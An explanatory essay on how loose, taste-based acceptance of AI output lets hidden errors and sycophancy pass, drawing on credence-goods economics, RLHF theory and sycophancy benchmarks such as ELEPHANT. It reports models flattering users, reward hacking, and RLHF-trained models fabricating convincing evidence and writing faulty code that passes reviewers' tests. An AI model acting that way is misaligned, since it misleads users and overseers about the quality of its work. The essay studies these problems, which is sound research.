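# Where loose acceptability standards let subtle AI errors and misbehaviour go unnoticed

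## What makes a standard for accepting AI work loose?

When a generative AI system produces text, pictures or code, someone has to decide whether the result is good enough to use. For code, they can run a test that the program passes or fails. The standard is usually looser for an advertising slogan, a summary of a report, advice about a quarrel with a sibling or a sketch for a film set, where the person who asked for the work only has to like it or find it plausible. People working on AI safety worry that errors, flattery and less visible defects build up in this kind of work, because no other check would catch a flaw that does not bother the user.

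In an invented but ordinary case, a manager asks a model to summarise data that OpenAI released in October 2026 on what people ask ChatGPT. The model writes: "Work now accounts for less than a third of ChatGPT use, as people turn to it for advice." The sentence is fluent, and its number is right. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, the trade journalist Luís Rijo (2026) went through the release's 24 spreadsheets and found that 32.2% of requests were work-related. But the data covers only the plans that individuals usually manage for themselves. On the page that presents the figures, *Signals individual data* (2026), OpenAI warns that they exclude enterprise customers and the coding agent Codex, and so probably underrepresent business use. The summary wrongly applies a finding about consumer accounts to all ChatGPT use.

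The manager probably wouldn't notice, because they asked for a summary in order to skip the release. Colleagues who see the sentence on a slide have even less information. Someone would have to open OpenAI's page, find the paragraph on scope and compare it with the summary, which could easily take as much time as the summary saved.

*Ground truth* is a correct answer, known independently of the reviewer's opinion, that someone can check an output against. In the manager's case, it is whatever OpenAI's release supports. An *acceptance standard* is the test, stated or not, that an output must pass before someone uses it. The manager's was something like "does this sound like a competent summary?" A standard is *loose* when it rests on taste or plausibility, so that many different outputs would pass. A *false acceptance* is a flawed output that a reviewer passes.

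*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) examines what could go wrong if AI agents took over safety research. It places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea taken from the researcher Jan Leike. A *crisp task*, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear evaluation criteria: people can verify success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. A *fuzzy task* lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the output, as they do about what a research paper implies.

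Bowkis and colleagues then divide fuzzy tasks by how well people judge them. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy, since it is hard to write down exactly what makes the answer right, yet almost anyone can judge it. They call a task *hard to supervise* when human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. They count writing as easy to supervise, which is open to dispute. A larger panel of reviewers would average out random errors, but if the reviewers all lean the same way, enlarging the panel increases confidence without improving accuracy. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light travelled. Physicists widely accepted it without good evidence until the experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up.

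A standard is loose because of how someone accepts the work, not because the task is fuzzy. Whether the figure in the manager's summary covered all of ChatGPT or only part of it was a fairly crisp question, but the standard was loose because nobody asked it. A programmer who merges code after a glance, without running it, also applies a loose standard to a crisp task.

### Why standards end up loose

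Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task easy to verify and therefore, Wei argues, easy to train AI on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, people can check many solutions at once, the check tracks quality closely, and people can rank solutions from worse to better. Work can lack these properties for different reasons, and the reason determines whether anyone could tighten the standard.

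A standard can be loose because many different answers are good. Ten art directors who commission a picture of a flooded city, or a slogan, will prefer ten different versions, and none of them is mistaken. There is no ground truth for the output as a whole, so taste is the proper standard, and a stricter one would mostly reject good work. But parts of the output can still be right or wrong. If an advertisement claims that a face cream halves wrinkles in a week, that claim is true or false however much the client likes it. A client who approves the whole advertisement on taste can accept the claim without checking it.

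In other cases a right answer exists, but nobody checks the output against it. One example is whether a summary is faithful to its source. Mochen Yang's blog post *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives examples of tasks that are easier to check: unit tests can check code, a calculator can check arithmetic, the proof assistant Lean can check mathematical proofs, and a click shows whether a web link is real. Software can run several of these checks repeatedly until the output passes. A summary has no equally easy test. The obvious check is to read the source, which is the work the user wanted to avoid.

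Actual conversations suggest that users rarely check AI answers. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from a single year, shared by an opt-in panel in the United States. In conversations about politics, users asked for evidence 0.22% of the time and brought in an outside source 0.36% of the time. They reacted to the answers in only 19% of these conversations, and in 80% of disputes they asserted a view they already held. These figures probably understate checking, since the chats don't show what users looked up elsewhere, but the undercount would have to be enormous for checking to be common.

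A conversational manner seems to make matters worse. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which users trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong".

A standard can also be loose because the result of the work shows late or never. Personal advice is the clearest case. Someone who asks whether to leave a job, and then leaves, never finds out what would have happened had they stayed, and a bad year afterwards might have nothing to do with the advice. Some advice can eventually be checked, such as a prediction that a landlord will back down, but by then the user has long since accepted the answer and may not connect the outcome with it.

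Users can judge on the spot only whether a chatbot seemed informed and helpful, and it can seem so while being inaccurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. Participants whose chatbot argued for the conspiracy rated it as more informative and collaborative, and reported greater trust in AI, than those whose chatbot debunked it. The researchers had allowed the models to lie, and a simple instruction to provide only accurate information made the pro-conspiracy chatbots far less effective. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that everyday chatbots mislead people, but it gives fairly good reason to think that user approval would not reveal it if they did.

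The reasons can overlap. For example, advice about a medicine may have a right answer that nobody looks up and an outcome that takes months to appear. The table gives the typical situation for four kinds of work.

| Work | What the user judges | What someone could check | Who could notice a flaw | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising copy | Tone, fit with the brand, whether it catches the eye | Each factual claim about product and price; closeness to existing slogans | The client's lawyers or product staff; failing them, a buyer, competitor or regulator | Before publication, if someone goes through the claims; otherwise after a complaint |
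| Personal advice | Whether it sounds sensible and kind | The facts it relies on; whether the answer changes when the other party tells the story | The user, a friend, a professional who knows the situation | Weeks or years later, or never |
| Summaries | Fluency, and whether the main points seem to be there | Every statement, against the source | Anyone who knows the source, above all its author | At once, if someone opens the source; otherwise when a decision goes wrong |
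| Concept art | Mood, style, appeal | Match with the written brief; whether anyone could build the object; closeness to another artist's work | The modellers and set builders who work from it; the artist it resembles | When production starts, or after release |

Outside of advice, the person who accepts the work is seldom the person best placed to notice what is wrong with it.

### How much AI use is of this kind

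Usage statistics sort requests by topic, not by how people decide to accept the answers, so the share of AI work held to a loose standard can only be estimated. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations and found that nearly 80% involved practical guidance, seeking information or writing. Computer programming was a relatively small share.

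OpenAI's October 2026 release extends that work to a million consumer messages a month, all from adults, with a language model doing the sorting. In September 2026, Rijo reports, practical guidance was the largest topic at 28.1% of requests. It takes in how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and health and fitness questions. Writing, which includes editing, translation, fiction and summaries, had fallen from 34.1% in July 2024 to 21.4%. Images and other media had risen from 2.0% to 8.8%, while help with programming, maths and data analysis had dropped from 13.5% to 4.6%. (The new series does not line up exactly with the 2025 paper, as Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, points out, because OpenAI enlarged the sample and restated earlier months.)

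Guidance, writing and media make up 58.3% of consumer requests. That total includes some work with firm right answers, such as algebra tutoring, but leaves out factual questions, which have right answers that users seldom check. Loose standards probably apply to around half of consumer requests, and possibly many more.

The share of *all* AI use must be different, and it can't be worked out from this data. OpenAI leaves out Codex, so a programmer who moves from the chat window to the coding agent is no longer counted, which may account for part of the fall in technical help. But not all work use is strictly checked either. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that making decisions was the largest activity in American work requests, at 21.6%, and that requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year.

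The mix of uses differs in other samples, but the overall pattern holds. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) puts writing at 33% of conversations and practical guidance at only 15%. In India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, personal use makes up 55 to 64% of conversations and writing is the largest topic within work, according to another paper titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026).

### From liking to training, and the flaws at issue

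User approval also matters because developers train models on it. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare outputs for the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score outputs so that the gap between two scores predicts which output people would pick. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. Because human raters are slow and expensive, developers also use an *AI judge*, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge may use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that, for example, adds points for covering the main finding and subtracts points for an unsupported claim. With any of these methods, training can raise the score without making the model better at the intended task, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

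Approval can easily let through *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy or sound judgement. It includes *social sycophancy*, the excessive protection of the user's self-image, which can occur even where no fact is in dispute, as when a model assures someone that they behaved well in a quarrel when they did not. *Quality drift* is a gradual or unannounced decline in output quality, across model versions or across repeated edits of the same text. A *hidden flaw* is a bias, trait or defect of a model that a reader cannot see in its individual outputs. For example, if an image generator always draws engineers as men, each picture looks fine, and the pattern is visible only across many pictures.

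None of this shows that loosely accepted work has more flaws than strictly checked work. People may just notice fewer of its flaws. In a made-up example, 200 of 1,000 pieces of AI-written code are flawed and tests catch 90% of the flawed pieces, so the team sees 180 failures and accepts 20 flawed pieces. Only 50 of 1,000 AI-written summaries are flawed, but readers catch 10% of those, so they see 5 failures and accept 45 flawed summaries. The summaries had a quarter as many flaws as the code but more than twice as many false acceptances, yet anyone counting complaints would conclude that the code was the problem.

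In this example, the loose standard let more flaws through but did not change how many the model produced. Whether loose acceptance also leads models to produce more flaws, or flaws that readers are especially bad at catching, depends on what happens when approval feeds back into training.

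## Why would flaws collect where acceptance is loose?

Flaws can collect in accepted work without the model getting any worse, as long as reviewers catch some flaws more easily than others. Suppose a model writes 100 drafts. Ten have a visible flaw, such as a missing paragraph, and ten others have a hidden one, such as a wrong date in a sentence that reads well. The reviewer rejects ten drafts, nine with a visible flaw and one with a hidden flaw. Of the 90 accepted drafts, ten are flawed, nine of them with a hidden flaw.

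The review cut the share of flawed drafts from 20% to 11%, but the share of flaws that were hidden rose from 50% to 90%. The reviewer also gets a misleading impression of the model, because nine of the ten drafts they rejected had visible flaws. A second reviewer with the same habits would have to read all 90 accepted drafts to catch about two more flaws, or fewer if both reviewers miss the same things.

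If the reviewer instead checked every date and figure against a source, and caught 90% of both kinds of flaw, they would reject 18 drafts. The remaining 82 would include two flawed drafts instead of ten, even though the model is the same.

Flaws pile up over months only if they also stay unnoticed after acceptance. A bug may crash a program a week later and lead the programmer to check the code. A wrong date on a slide causes no such failure, and a colleague may copy it into the next report.

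### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Economists have studied this problem in markets unrelated to AI. In 1970 Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when buyers learn their quality. Buyers can judge a *search good*, such as clothing, by inspecting it before they pay, but they learn the quality of an *experience good*, such as wine, by using it. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added *credence goods*, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples.

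Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) explain in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that later economists have used the term in two ways. Some mean goods where buyers don't know what they need but can tell whether what they bought worked. A driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new engine. Others mean goods where buyers know what they want but never learn whether they got it, such as organic food or tuna caught without harming dolphins. An AI summary is closer to the second kind, because the reader wants a faithful summary but can't tell from reading it whether it is one. Personal advice is even harder to judge, because the user may not know either what they need or whether the answer supplied it.

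*AI as a Credence Good* (2026) models competition between AI providers. Users can usually observe price, speed and interface quality, but they can often only partly observe reliability and the later consequences of errors, even after use. If so, a provider competing for users has a stronger reason to improve what users can see.

Some evidence suggests that buyers who can't judge a service are served differently from those who can. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study of seven major operations, in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of them than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This fits the idea that surgeons operate too readily on patients who can't question them, although doctors' families may also be healthier.

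Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin with the everyday advice to ask for the old part when a mechanic replaces one in your car. The old part shows that the mechanic replaced something, but only a customer who can recognise a worn part learns whether the repair was necessary. Asking a chatbot for a link has much the same limitation. A working link shows that the page exists, but the user still has to read it to find out whether it supports the claim.

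Dulleck and colleagues tested several remedies in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Sellers learned whether a buyer needed a cheap or an expensive treatment, then chose what to supply and what to charge. Across 16 versions of the market, the researchers varied four things: whether sellers had to supply a sufficient treatment (liability), whether they had to charge for what they had actually supplied (verifiability), whether buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and whether buyers could choose between sellers.

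Liability made a large difference. Verifiability had at best a small effect, and letting sellers build a reputation had little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient, because sellers often supplied too little.

This is a reason to doubt that users will eliminate hidden flaws by switching between chatbots. The buyers in the experiment at least learned whether their treatment had worked, while readers of a summary usually don't find out whether it is accurate. But the theory of credence goods is better at explaining why poor quality survives in such a market than why AI systems would produce it. A dishonest mechanic knows that the repair is unnecessary and profits from it, while a model can get a date wrong without anyone intending the error or gaining from it.

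### When checking costs more than the work

Buyers could in principle pay someone to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that they increasingly won't, because AI makes work cheaper much faster than it makes human checking cheaper. In their model, the cost of verifying a task is

cost to verify = w × t ÷ S

Here w is the checker's wage, S is the checker's experience, and t is the *feedback latency*, the time it takes to learn the true outcome. This is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. The model includes waiting time as well as working time because whoever signs off on a decision is responsible for it until the outcome is known.

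Each task also has a verification budget, the most someone would pay to have it checked. When AI can do a task more cheaply than a person, but checking the output costs more than this budget, the task falls into what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone". Organisations then have a financial reason to use the output unchecked. The budget depends partly on who bears the harm from mistakes, so it shrinks where that harm is spread thinly or the penalty for failure is small. Liability helps in this model too, because it makes checking worth paying for.

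Hiring more experienced experts may not solve the problem. They need less time for each check, but Catalini and colleagues suggest that wages may rise faster than experience does. For example, if wages were proportional to experience raised to the power of 1.5, an expert with four times the experience would need a quarter of the time but charge eight times as much per hour, so the check would cost twice as much.

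Even a short delay can lead people to skip the check, since checking a summary can take as much time as the summary saved. Fahn and Li describe the temptation to rubber-stamp polished drafts and give the example of a 237-page government report by Deloitte Australia. In October 2025 the firm agreed to refund part of its fee because the report contained apparent AI errors, including citations to papers that don't exist. A search for each title would probably have exposed the fake citations.

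Catalini and colleagues worry most about work whose results take a long time to show, such as corporate strategy, which they call "dangerously easy to fake". An AI agent can produce good quarterly figures or persuasive arguments while the real failure takes years to appear. They also warn against having AI check AI. This lowers the measured cost of verification, but if the checker has the same blind spots as the AI that produced the work, it will miss the same flaws.

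Catalini and colleagues' model seems to measure the wrong thing for everyday chatbot use, though. They put chat and images among the tasks that people can verify in seconds, and use this to explain why people adopted them first. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article on their work, adds summaries to the list. But a user can tell in seconds only whether a summary reads well, not whether it is faithful. If people mistake quick acceptance for quick verification, unchecked work is already common in ordinary chatbot use, well before agents take on months-long projects. How common is unclear, since Catalini and colleagues' paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how much work falls into each zone.

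Catalini told Murray that unverified output is like technical debt, the work that programmers put off when they take shortcuts, and that "at some point, it'll come due". This is probably right for code that crashes or a bridge that cracks, but the fault in a biased summary or a flattering answer may never be discovered, because nobody traces the later bad decision back to it.

### What happens when models train on approval

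So far the model has stayed the same. But developers also train models on human approval, which can reduce rejections either by removing flaws or by making them harder for the reviewer to notice. Take 1,000 drafts with the same flaw rates as before, so that the reviewer rejects 100 and 11% of the accepted drafts are flawed. If training removes half of the visible flaws, rejections fall to 55 and the flawed share of accepted drafts falls to 10%. If training instead turns half of the visible flaws into hidden ones, rejections fall to 60, but the flawed share rises to 15%. Someone who watches only the rejection rate would see nearly the same improvement in both cases.

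Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on approval makes one particular flaw more common. They look at prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and count an answer as sycophantic if it agrees. RLHF searches for a model whose answers earn a high reward without moving too far from the *base model* that training started with. In the ideal case, for a given prompt, the solution is

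q(y) = p(y) × exp(βr(y)) ÷ Z

where p(y) is the probability that the base model gives answer y, r(y) is the answer's reward, and q(y) is its probability after training. Z just makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β says how hard training pushes towards high rewards. At β = 0 nothing changes, and as β grows, the highest-scoring answers crowd out the rest.

Suppose that 40% of the base model's answers agree with a user's mistake and 60% correct it. The reward model gives every agreeing answer 1.0 and every correction 0.5. At β = 1, the agreeing answers get a weight of 0.4 × exp(1.0), or about 1.09, and the corrections get 0.6 × exp(0.5), or about 0.99. Agreement rises from 40% to 52% of answers. At β = 3, it reaches 75%. In this example, training makes existing wrong answers more frequent without teaching the model any new falsehoods.

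Even a fairly mild preference for agreement among raters can produce this. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which developers commonly use to fit reward models to people's choices, a difference of 0.5 means raters pick the agreeing answer about 62% of the time. At β = 3, this preference nearly doubles the rate of agreement.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let g be any trait of an answer, such as 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Then

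change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(βr)) ÷ Z

where Cov is the covariance across the base model's answers to the prompt. In words, training makes a trait more common exactly when answers with that trait tend to have a high exponential reward. When β is small, the direction depends on something simpler, the *mean reward gap*, which is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of corrections. If the gap is positive, light training increases sycophancy.

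Under stronger training pressure, a developer who compares only average rewards can wrongly predict which behaviour will become more common. Suppose 19 out of 20 agreeing answers get a reward of 0, the other one, which is unusually charming, gets 4, and every correction gets 0.5. Corrections average 0.5 and agreeing answers average 0.2, so light training makes agreement rarer. But with stronger training, at β = 1, agreement rises from 40% to 60%, and most of those agreeing answers are now the charming one.

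The shift also depends on how divided the base model's answers were. With the rewards from the first example, a base model that agreed with the mistake 1% of the time would agree only about 4% of the time at β = 3. Base models' answers are probably more divided on whether a business plan is promising than on the capital of France. If so, training can shift their answers more on questions of judgement, though Shapira and colleagues didn't test this.

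The same thing happens without further training when developers generate several answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest. This method is called *best-of-N*, and the more answers developers generate, the more strongly it selects for whatever the reward model scores highly.

The reward gap comes only from raters' comparisons of an agreeing answer with a correcting one. Raters may prefer the answer that feels more supportive, or they may share the user's misconception. The bias is towards whichever view the user expressed, so raters don't have to favour one side of a debate, and the trained model can end up agreeing with people who hold opposite views. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers. If so, ratings from chatbot users would be more biased than ratings from people who didn't write the prompts.

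If unit tests or a proof checker reward wrong answers during training, somebody specified the test badly and can repair it. When the reward comes from a looser standard, such as human preferences, the reward model may favour wrong answers because it reproduces those preferences accurately, in which case there is no bug to fix.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by taking factual questions from existing benchmarks and adding pressure from the user, such as a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-N selection then increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and reduced it on the others,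 as the theory predicts.

So on most prompts the reward models preferred the correction, which is a point in favour of RLHF. The figure covers factual questions scored by public reward models, so we can infer little from it about the private reward models of large developers or about matters of taste. Researchers have to measure directly whether models are more sycophantic when they give personal advice.

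### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false view:

corrected reward = r − λA

Here A is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty applies only to prompts known to contain a false stance. Shapira and colleagues choose λ just large enough that training doesn't make the model more sycophantic than the base model. In the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.5, λ would be 0.5, so both answers would earn 0.5 and agreement would stay at 40%. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy the base model already had. They prove that, of all the trained models that are no more sycophantic than the base model, this penalty produces the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

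They didn't train a model with the penalty, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. In practice, A has to come from a detector that recognises agreement, which is difficult because a neutral answer is often hard to tell from a soft endorsement. A model trained against an unreliable detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

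A more basic problem with using the method on loosely accepted work is that someone has to know which prompts contain a false stance. That's easy for a claim about the capital of Australia. But when a user thinks their poem is moving, or that their sister started the quarrel, the developer usually can't know whether the user is right, and in matters of taste there is no ground truth to check against. Penalising all agreement would also punish the model for praising a good poem.

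### Can training make errors more convincing?

Sycophancy is only one way for a model to win approval without improving. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF also makes wrong answers harder to recognise. They used small models, based on Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder, on two kinds of task that have right answers. The models either answered a question about a long text and argued for their answer, or wrote a program.

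The researchers then asked people to judge the results under time pressure. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer, with the text in front of them, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. After RLHF, reviewers approved more of the work, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, while correctness barely improved. False acceptances rose sharply:

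| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues found that the trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the reviewers wrote. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so they didn't miss the errors through lack of effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models' errors misled people far less often.

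These results are weaker evidence than they appear that training on approval turns visible flaws into hidden ones. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the reading experiments. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but during training the model received only about the first 482. In more than 86% of cases, by GPT-4o's estimate, the shortened text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the text. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, the main thing the model could learn was how to persuade.

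Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups, the reading questions with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%, where guessing would give 50%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. When they kept the newer model and prompts but withheld the full stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell. The full stories therefore seem to account for most of the gain in accuracy, but the original decline may also have depended on the older model or its prompts. The researchers didn't repeat the tests with human reviewers.

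Wen and colleagues replied that the reward model's flaws were intentional. They had designed it to imitate a judge with limited information, since people short of time can't read a long source for every answer they judge. They added that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that they had never told the models to deceive people or explicitly rewarded them for it.

This part of the reply is stronger than it may look, because a judge who never opens the source is realistic for loosely accepted work. The manager in the earlier example judged the summary that way. But this doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that had to answer, which can't learn to be right without it, however good the judge is. Chandna and colleagues also point out that the paper never mentioned these restrictions, even though it presented the set-up as standard.

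The reading results therefore don't show how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The programming result is more reliable, but still uncertain. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that experiment, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

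They also accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. The strength of the effect in a well-built training process remains unknown. Their repaired experiment gives some reason for optimism, because RLHF made the model more accurate once the reward model could compare its answers with the story. A developer could supply the source text for a summary in the same way, but there is no such text for advice on whether to leave a job.

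## Does AI flatter more when advice has no right answer?

To see how chatbots handle advice that has no right answer, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a Reddit post by someone who had been pretending to their girlfriend to be unemployed and asked if this was wrong. The model said it wasn't, and that their actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. Many people would call this reply flattery, though nothing in it is factually false.

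Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *ELEPHANT* to introduce a benchmark, or standard test, for social sycophancy. They build on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of *face*, the image of themselves that people want others to accept. A reply can protect the user's face by affirming them or by not challenging them. To decide how much protection is too much, they compare models with human advisers. They also check whether a model tells both sides of a quarrel what they want to hear.

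### Are models more flattering than people?

ELEPHANT covers four behaviours. In *validation*, the model tells users that their feelings or views are justified. In *indirectness*, it hedges or makes vague suggestions instead of giving clear guidance. In *framing*, it accepts the user's description of the situation, including any doubtful assumptions. In *moral sycophancy*, it takes the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is.

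For the first three behaviours, GPT-4o judges whether each reply shows the behaviour. A model's score is the share of its replies judged to show it, minus the same share for human replies, so a score of zero means the model does it as often as people do. Three experts also labelled 450 examples, and GPT-4o agreed with their majority verdict at least 83% of the time for each behaviour.

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and several whose weights anyone can download. On 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, the models showed all three behaviours much more often than people did:

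| Behaviour | Models | People | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| Indirectness | 84% | 21% | 63 |
| Framing | 88% | 60% | 28 |

The researchers then used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. The average gap was 46 points, close to the 47 points for general advice. The paper's abstract gives 45 points for the two sets combined.

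The human advisers in this comparison are unusual, though. The general-advice replies came from Reddit users and professional columnists, and the replies to the forum posts were top-voted comments. A forum that votes on who is to blame probably rewards bluntness, and a friend or counsellor might offer more comfort. In one reply that ELEPHANT counts as sycophantic, a model told a mother who wanted more confidence in making friends that her feelings were completely normal. The human reply suggested joining a mother-and-baby group, which is more useful, but it's hard to see what harm the model's reassurance did.

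Cheng and colleagues accept that comfort is sometimes appropriate and leave open how a model should ideally behave. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, and 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The experts generally counted flattery and unwarranted praise as sycophantic, but were divided on deference shown through tone, softened feedback or avoidance of criticism.

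The large gaps for validation and indirectness are therefore better evidence of how models talk than of whether their advice is bad. The framing gap is smaller but more worrying, because advice that starts from a false premise can be wrong throughout. ELEPHANT also includes 3,777 statements that rest on an assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". Models left the assumption unchallenged 86% of the time. There were no human replies to compare with, so the researchers used a coin flip as the baseline. Some of these assumptions are presumably true, but one sentence doesn't give a model enough information to determine which.

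### Giving a model both sides of a quarrel

The two-sided test avoids most of the trouble with Reddit's norms. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other party's point of view. They then asked each model for only a verdict on both versions. A model's verdict might reasonably differ from Reddit's, but a model that clears both parties to the same dispute isn't applying a consistent standard.

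On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude and Gemini, 40% for GPT-4o, and 68% for the small Llama-3-8B.

This test depends on the rewritten story being faithful to the original. Suppose someone shouts at a flatmate for eating the cake they had baked for their mother's birthday. If the flatmate's version mentions only "a cake in the fridge", a reader might reasonably decide that the flatmate did nothing wrong either. Wang audited the benchmark in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* and found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate of contradictory verdicts by 13 percentage points. If the same correction applied to the 11-model average, it would fall from 48% to about 35%, which is still high.

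A model can also score badly by being lenient with everybody. If it answered "not at fault" 70% of the time regardless of the story, it would clear both parties in 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7). The models could only choose between the two verdicts, so they could not answer that neither party behaved terribly.

One of ELEPHANT's experiments suggests that leniency is part of the explanation. ELEPHANT rewrote the prompts in the third person, so that users no longer seemed to be asking about themselves. GPT-4o still cleared both parties in 35% of pairs, compared with 40% before, and the rates for two Llama models barely changed. In GPT-4o's longer replies, the share of pairs in which it validated both sides fell much more, from 69% to 29%. The comforting language seems to depend on the user's involvement far more than the verdict does. GPT-4o may tend to excuse whoever's side of the story it hears.

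The result is similar for the user, because people usually tell their own side. But training a model to stop flattering users might not make it better at judging a one-sided account. Wang did find genuine sycophancy after varying the prompts, particularly where the model was already uncertain. Wang also found a rate of 49% for DeepSeek R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, compared with 66% for the same company's V3.

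### Facts and advice compared

None of this shows that models flatter more about advice than about facts. Rates in factual tests can be just as high. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite one study in which models switched from their initial answer to the user's answer 58.2% of the time, and another in which they agreed with users' errors 63.7% of the time on average. But the rate at which models give in to users' claims can't be compared directly with the rate at which they validate users' feelings.

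Tests of factual and social sycophancy rank models differently. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models give in when a user disputes a fact, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests social sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues note that Llama-8B had twice the factual sycophancy rate of Llama-70B in earlier work, yet the two had similar social sycophancy scores. A good result on factual questions is therefore poor evidence that a model will give candid advice.

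Tuning a model for truthfulness doesn't reliably make it less sycophantic when it gives general advice, either. Cheng and colleagues tested two Llama models that other researchers had tuned this way. The smaller one was about as sycophantic on general advice as before. The larger one validated users much less, and the gap between its validation rate and people's fell from 56 points to 18. But it accepted users' framing almost as often as before and still cleared both parties of wrongdoing in 62% of pairs.

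Conversations with real users allow a fairer comparison between topics, because a researcher can apply the same measure to all of them. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its chatbot from March and April 2026, kept roughly 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and then picked out those in which people wanted personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Anthropic reports sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

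Claude, at least, seems to flatter more on some subjects where right answers are scarce. The evidence is only suggestive, because all of these conversations were about personal guidance and Anthropic was assessing its own product. It's also unclear how much praise a spiritual experience warrants, so part of the 38% may reflect the classifier's judgement rather than Claude's behaviour.

The 9% is lower than ELEPHANT's figures, but they aren't directly comparable because Anthropic used a stricter definition and most people asking for guidance haven't done anything that a forum would condemn. The classifier also had only the user's account, so it couldn't detect that Claude's sympathy was misplaced if, for example, the user left out that they had started the quarrel.

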